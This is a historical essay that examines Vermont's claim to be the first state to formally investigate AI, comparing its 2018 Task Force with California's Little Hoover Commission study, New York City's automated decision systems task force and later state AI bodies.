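In its final report, the Task Force called Vermont the first state to launch a formal investigation of AI. The press repeated the claim in varying forms in January 2020. StateScoop described the Task Force as "first-of-its-kind" but noted that other states had launched AI task forces. Bonette called Vermont the first state to form a taskforce on the role of AI, which is easier to defend than the Task Force's own claim because an existing state agency can investigate AI without a task force. Slone wrote more cautiously that Vermont was one of the first states to weigh in on AI's benefits and risks, but misdated the Task Force's creation to 2019.

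Vermont was apparently the first state to pass a law creating a body to study AI as a whole, but California both began and published such a study before Vermont did.

| Body | Starting point | Legal basis | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's task force | Law of January 11, 2018 | City law | Automated decisions by city agencies |
| California's Little Hoover Commission | Hearing of January 25, 2018 | Permanent commission under state law | AI as a whole |
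| Washington's Future of Work Task Force | Legislative session of early 2018 | State law | Changes in work, including automation |
| Vermont's Task Force | Law of May 21, 2018 | State law | AI as a whole |
| New York State's commission | Law of 2019 | State law | How to regulate AI, robotics and automation |
| Alabama's commission | Resolution of 2019 | Joint resolution of the legislature | Growth and uses of AI and related technology |

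### California's earlier study

The Little Hoover Commission reviews how California's state government works and recommends improvements. It held a hearing on AI in Sacramento on January 25, 2018, one day after Cina presented H.378 to the Vermont House committee. The commission told the audience that it intended to produce a report with policy recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 459* (2019).

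Vermont legislators had been told about the California study. Bruce Duncan of the Terasem Movement Foundation cited it as already under way when he testified in Vermont in February 2018, three months before Act 137 became law. His first reference was titled *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the same title as the Sacramento hearing. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute that promotes technological innovation, testified at that hearing and also used its title for his written testimony (Atkinson, 2018).

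The commission held two advisory meetings, in May and August, and sent its report to the governor and legislature on November 27, 2018. By then Vermont's Task Force had been meeting for less than three months, and its own report was more than a year away. California's report also came seven months before the Task Force's original deadline of June 30, 2019.

The Little Hoover Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is broad enough to rival Vermont's study, although the title of the hearing suggests a narrow study of jobs. It also covers public services, education, privacy, bias and investment. Its definition of AI, a quality of programs that can sense, reason, act and adapt like humans, is about as broad as Act 137's. The commission listed regulatory options ranging from industry standards for explaining algorithms to government approval before a product goes on sale. It advised California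 to learn more before taking "permanent and disruptive action", which is very close to the position Vermont's legislators took that spring.

The Task Force knew of the California study but treated it as different because it considered the commission a "quasi-state agency". California law offers little support for that description. *Government Code section 8501* begins, "There is in the state government the Milton Marks 'Little Hoover' Commission", and gives it 13 members. Four are sitting legislators. The governor appoints five members of the public, and legislative leaders appoint the other four. The commission also has its own entry in the state budget.

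The word "quasi" could refer to the commission's independence. That budget entry, California's *8780 Milton Marks Little Hoover Commission*, describes it as the state's "only independent and citizen-based oversight mechanism." Its public members are unpaid, and it can only recommend changes. But Vermont's Task Force was also unpaid and could only advise. Private organizations chose some of its members, while public officials choose every member of the California commission. If independence from elected officials makes a body only partly a state agency, "quasi" fits the Task Force at least as well.

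A better reason to treat the two differently is that Vermont's legislature created a body solely to study AI. The Little Hoover Commission has existed since 1962 and conducts four or five reviews of state government a year. It apparently took up AI as one more subject, without a law directing it to. Its study was also lighter, with one formal hearing and two advisory meetings, while the Task Force met for 16 months. These differences support Bonette's claim about the first taskforce, but not the Task Force's own claim about the first formal investigation. The Commission took testimony in the Capitol and reported to the governor and legislature, so its study was also a formal investigation in the ordinary sense.

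The commission listed Vermont among states with "a head start" on AI, and its chair, Pedro Nava, said that Vermont, Indiana and Massachusetts had begun initiatives that exceeded California's (YubaNet, 2018). Nava was trying to persuade California's leaders to act, so he had a reason to be generous to other states. He was also comparing what state governments had done about AI, not who had studied it first. By that measure, his claim was reasonable for Vermont, which had passed a law. In April 2019, California legislators were still considering separate bills to create an AI commission, an advisory commission and a working group.

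### New York City and the other states

New York City's law preceded Vermont's by four months. The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), known as Local Law 49, gave the mayor 120 days to convene a task force, which then had 18 months to report. The task force had to recommend how a person affected by an automated decision could get an explanation of it, how the city could check whether a system disproportionately affected groups such as racial minorities or older people, and what the city should do for anyone harmed by such a system.

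The law was broader than Vermont's in one respect, because it covered any computerized algorithm that helped an agency make decisions affecting the public, whether or not it used AI. Even a spreadsheet formula could qualify. But its scope was much narrower in another respect, since it applied only to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. The inquiry did not cover private employers' hiring software or the growth of an AI industry.

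New York City's law made it the first jurisdiction in the world to require a comprehensive review of its government's automated decision systems, according to the web page that carries the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Letter to the Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019). This does not contradict the claim that Vermont was the first state. Cina also introduced H.378 in February 2017, before the city's bill first appeared on the council's agenda on August 24 of that year, according to the council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017). As introduced, however, H.378 proposed a permanent commission, not the inquiry that Vermont eventually held.

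The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report in November 2019, two months before Vermont's. The report had a similar reception. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020), a law firm's survey of state and local AI bodies, says that at a council hearing in January 2020, the co-chairs acknowledged criticism that their recommendations had not gone far enough. The council then postponed a bill that would have required annual reports on every automated decision system the city used.

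Washington's legislature also acted before Vermont's, creating the Future of Work Task Force in a session that ended in early March 2018, more than two months before Scott signed Act 137. That group studied industry trends and ways to help workers and businesses respond to new technology, including AI. Massachusetts had set up a commission in November 2017 on education and training during technological change. Both states were studying one likely effect of AI, but neither had asked for a study of AI itself, so neither body rules out Vermont's claim to be first.

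New York State enacted the law creating its temporary, unpaid commission on AI regulation in 2019, a year after Act 137, and Vermont's Task Force used that year in an appendix to its final report. The New York commission was much like the Task Force, and would be a much stronger rival if it had been created in December 2017, the date that California's Little Hoover Commission gives. The Little Hoover Commission probably mistook a bill for a law, since its text switches from what New York lawmakers had "created" to what the commission "would" study. Alabama's commission, which had a very broad subject, also dates from 2019.

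### What participants said about the timing

Cina said he was motivated by the risks of AI and, at first, by the hope of attracting developers. His colleagues on the House committee spoke of catching up with a technology already in use. None of them told reporters in 2018 that they wanted Vermont to be the first state to study AI.

That ambition became more visible when the Task Force reported. John Cohn, a member who worked at IBM, told StateScoop that he believed in the "brave little state" and thought it should lead the others. "There's no federation of states talking about this," he said. Cina told Bonette that good policies in Vermont could set an example for the national conversation. Eugene Santos Jr., a Dartmouth engineering professor on the Task Force, thought it was time for "such a progressive state" to act before others did.

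These remarks show what members hoped their report would do. They are weaker evidence of why the legislature passed H.378, since Cohn and Santos were not legislators and all three spoke almost two years later, while promoting a proposal for a permanent commission.

### What probably explains it

The clearest difference between Vermont and other states was Cina, the only sponsor named in the Vermont Legislature's *H.378 (Act 137)* (2018). He introduced the bill six months before New York City's bill or any sign of interest from his colleagues, and he kept supporting it through both chambers. Without him, Vermont would probably have had no AI bill in 2017 and might well have had none in 2018.

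The bill had the same sponsor during the eleven months when nothing happened to it, so the sponsor's persistence does not explain why it passed. Terasem's robot, Bina48, may have helped by making AI a local subject, but it cannot be the reason the House reopened the bill, because the committee had taken it up three weeks before Duncan testified. It is unclear whether Cina knew of Terasem when he wrote the bill.

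The House also had a committee suited to the bill. Its Energy and Technology Committee was responsible for energy, telecommunications and information technology, according to *Legislative Report 2/21/2018*, a member's report to constituents (Yantachka, 2018). The state had created its Agency of Digital Services in 2017, and the committee was reviewing how the agency was consolidating computer systems and protecting them from attack. Members were therefore already hearing from officials who would later have to decide how the state used AI.

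AI was not the committee's main concern, though. Yantachka wrote about appliance standards, a district heating project, rural broadband, charging stations for electric cars and four million attempted cyberattacks on state systems, but did not mention H.378, on which the committee had held a hearing a week earlier. The bill seems to have been a minor item for at least one member, and a minor bill that appropriated no money and set no new rules for companies was easy to pass. None of the House committee's witnesses represented a commercial AI company, which suggests that the industry saw little in the bill to oppose or benefit from.

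Low cost made it easier for legislators to vote yes, but they could have passed an equally cheap bill in any year, and so could legislators elsewhere. Federal inaction has the same weakness as an explanation, since every state faced the same gap in federal policy and most did nothing about it that year. Federal policy on AI was thin. Gin (2018) described two identical bills, introduced in Congress in December 2017, that would have had the Secretary of Commerce set up an advisory committee on AI. Congress had not passed them when Vermont's House committee began its hearings, and the White House announced its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence only in May 2018, the month Scott signed Act 137.

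The hope of attracting business has a similar weakness as an explanation for why Vermont acted early. California had far more AI business to protect than Vermont could expect to attract, yet its legislature moved more slowly. Vermont's small industry may even have made the bill easier to pass, since a study in California could hurt or help some of the largest companies in the world. This is a guess, and nobody in the Vermont debate made that argument.

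### Other technology laws of 2018

Vermont's legislature passed other early technology laws that spring. Act 171, which became law the day after Scott signed Act 137, made Vermont the first state to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. It required them to register with the state every year and meet security standards. The legislature had ordered a study of data brokers in 2017 and regulated them only after receiving it, so a study bill could be a step toward a decision rather than a way to avoid one.

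Act 205 let companies that rely on blockchain, a shared digital record of transactions, organize as a special type of limited liability company. It was openly meant to bring business to the state, which was also an aim of the first version of H.378. Vermont was early but had competition. Delaware began allowing corporations to keep stock records on a blockchain in 2017, and Wyoming passed several blockchain laws in March 2018.

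Yantachka's committee was also looking for ways to enforce net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favor or block particular sites. The legislature passed a net neutrality law too, but after Washington and Oregon. The three laws are consistent with a legislature that was comfortable acting early on technology, sometimes before any other state. They are weaker evidence about the governor, who let the data broker law take effect without his signature. They also don't explain why the legislature was willing to act early, so they support the other explanations only loosely.

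### The spread of AI study bodies

Denise Reilly-Hughes, who leads Vermont's Agency of Digital Services, credited a later law, Act 132 of 2022, with creating the first state AI director and the first state AI council, according to VTDigger's *Final Reading* (2025). The council claim is doubtful because Alabama created a Council on Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence in 2021, though Vermont's council may have been the first to focus on a state government's own use of AI.

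Bonette wrote in January 2020 that about a dozen states had followed Vermont in setting up similar task forces, without naming them or giving a source. By 2026, such bodies were a routine part of state AI policy. That year's Government AI Landscape Assessment, by the nonprofit Code for America, found that many states had become better prepared for AI through task forces, executive orders, legislation and partnerships, although most were still at an early stage, according to Government Technology. The exact total depends on whether one counts workforce panels, permanent councils and groups that governors created by executive order. By mid-2026, Vermont itself had both a council under state law and the governor's economic task force.

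Bonette's "followed" may mean only that the other states acted later. New York is unlikely to have copied Act 137, because its proposal was apparently circulating by December 2017, before Vermont's House had turned H.378 into a task force bill. In California, the Assembly committee's 2019 analysis of a proposed AI commission relied heavily on the Little Hoover study and did not mention Vermont.

Legislators elsewhere noticed what Vermont was doing. Someone submitted testimony to Maryland's legislature in the form of Maruri's January 2022 article, which concerned Vermont's 2022 commission bill rather than Act 137. The submission does not show that Maryland legislators borrowed anything from either measure.
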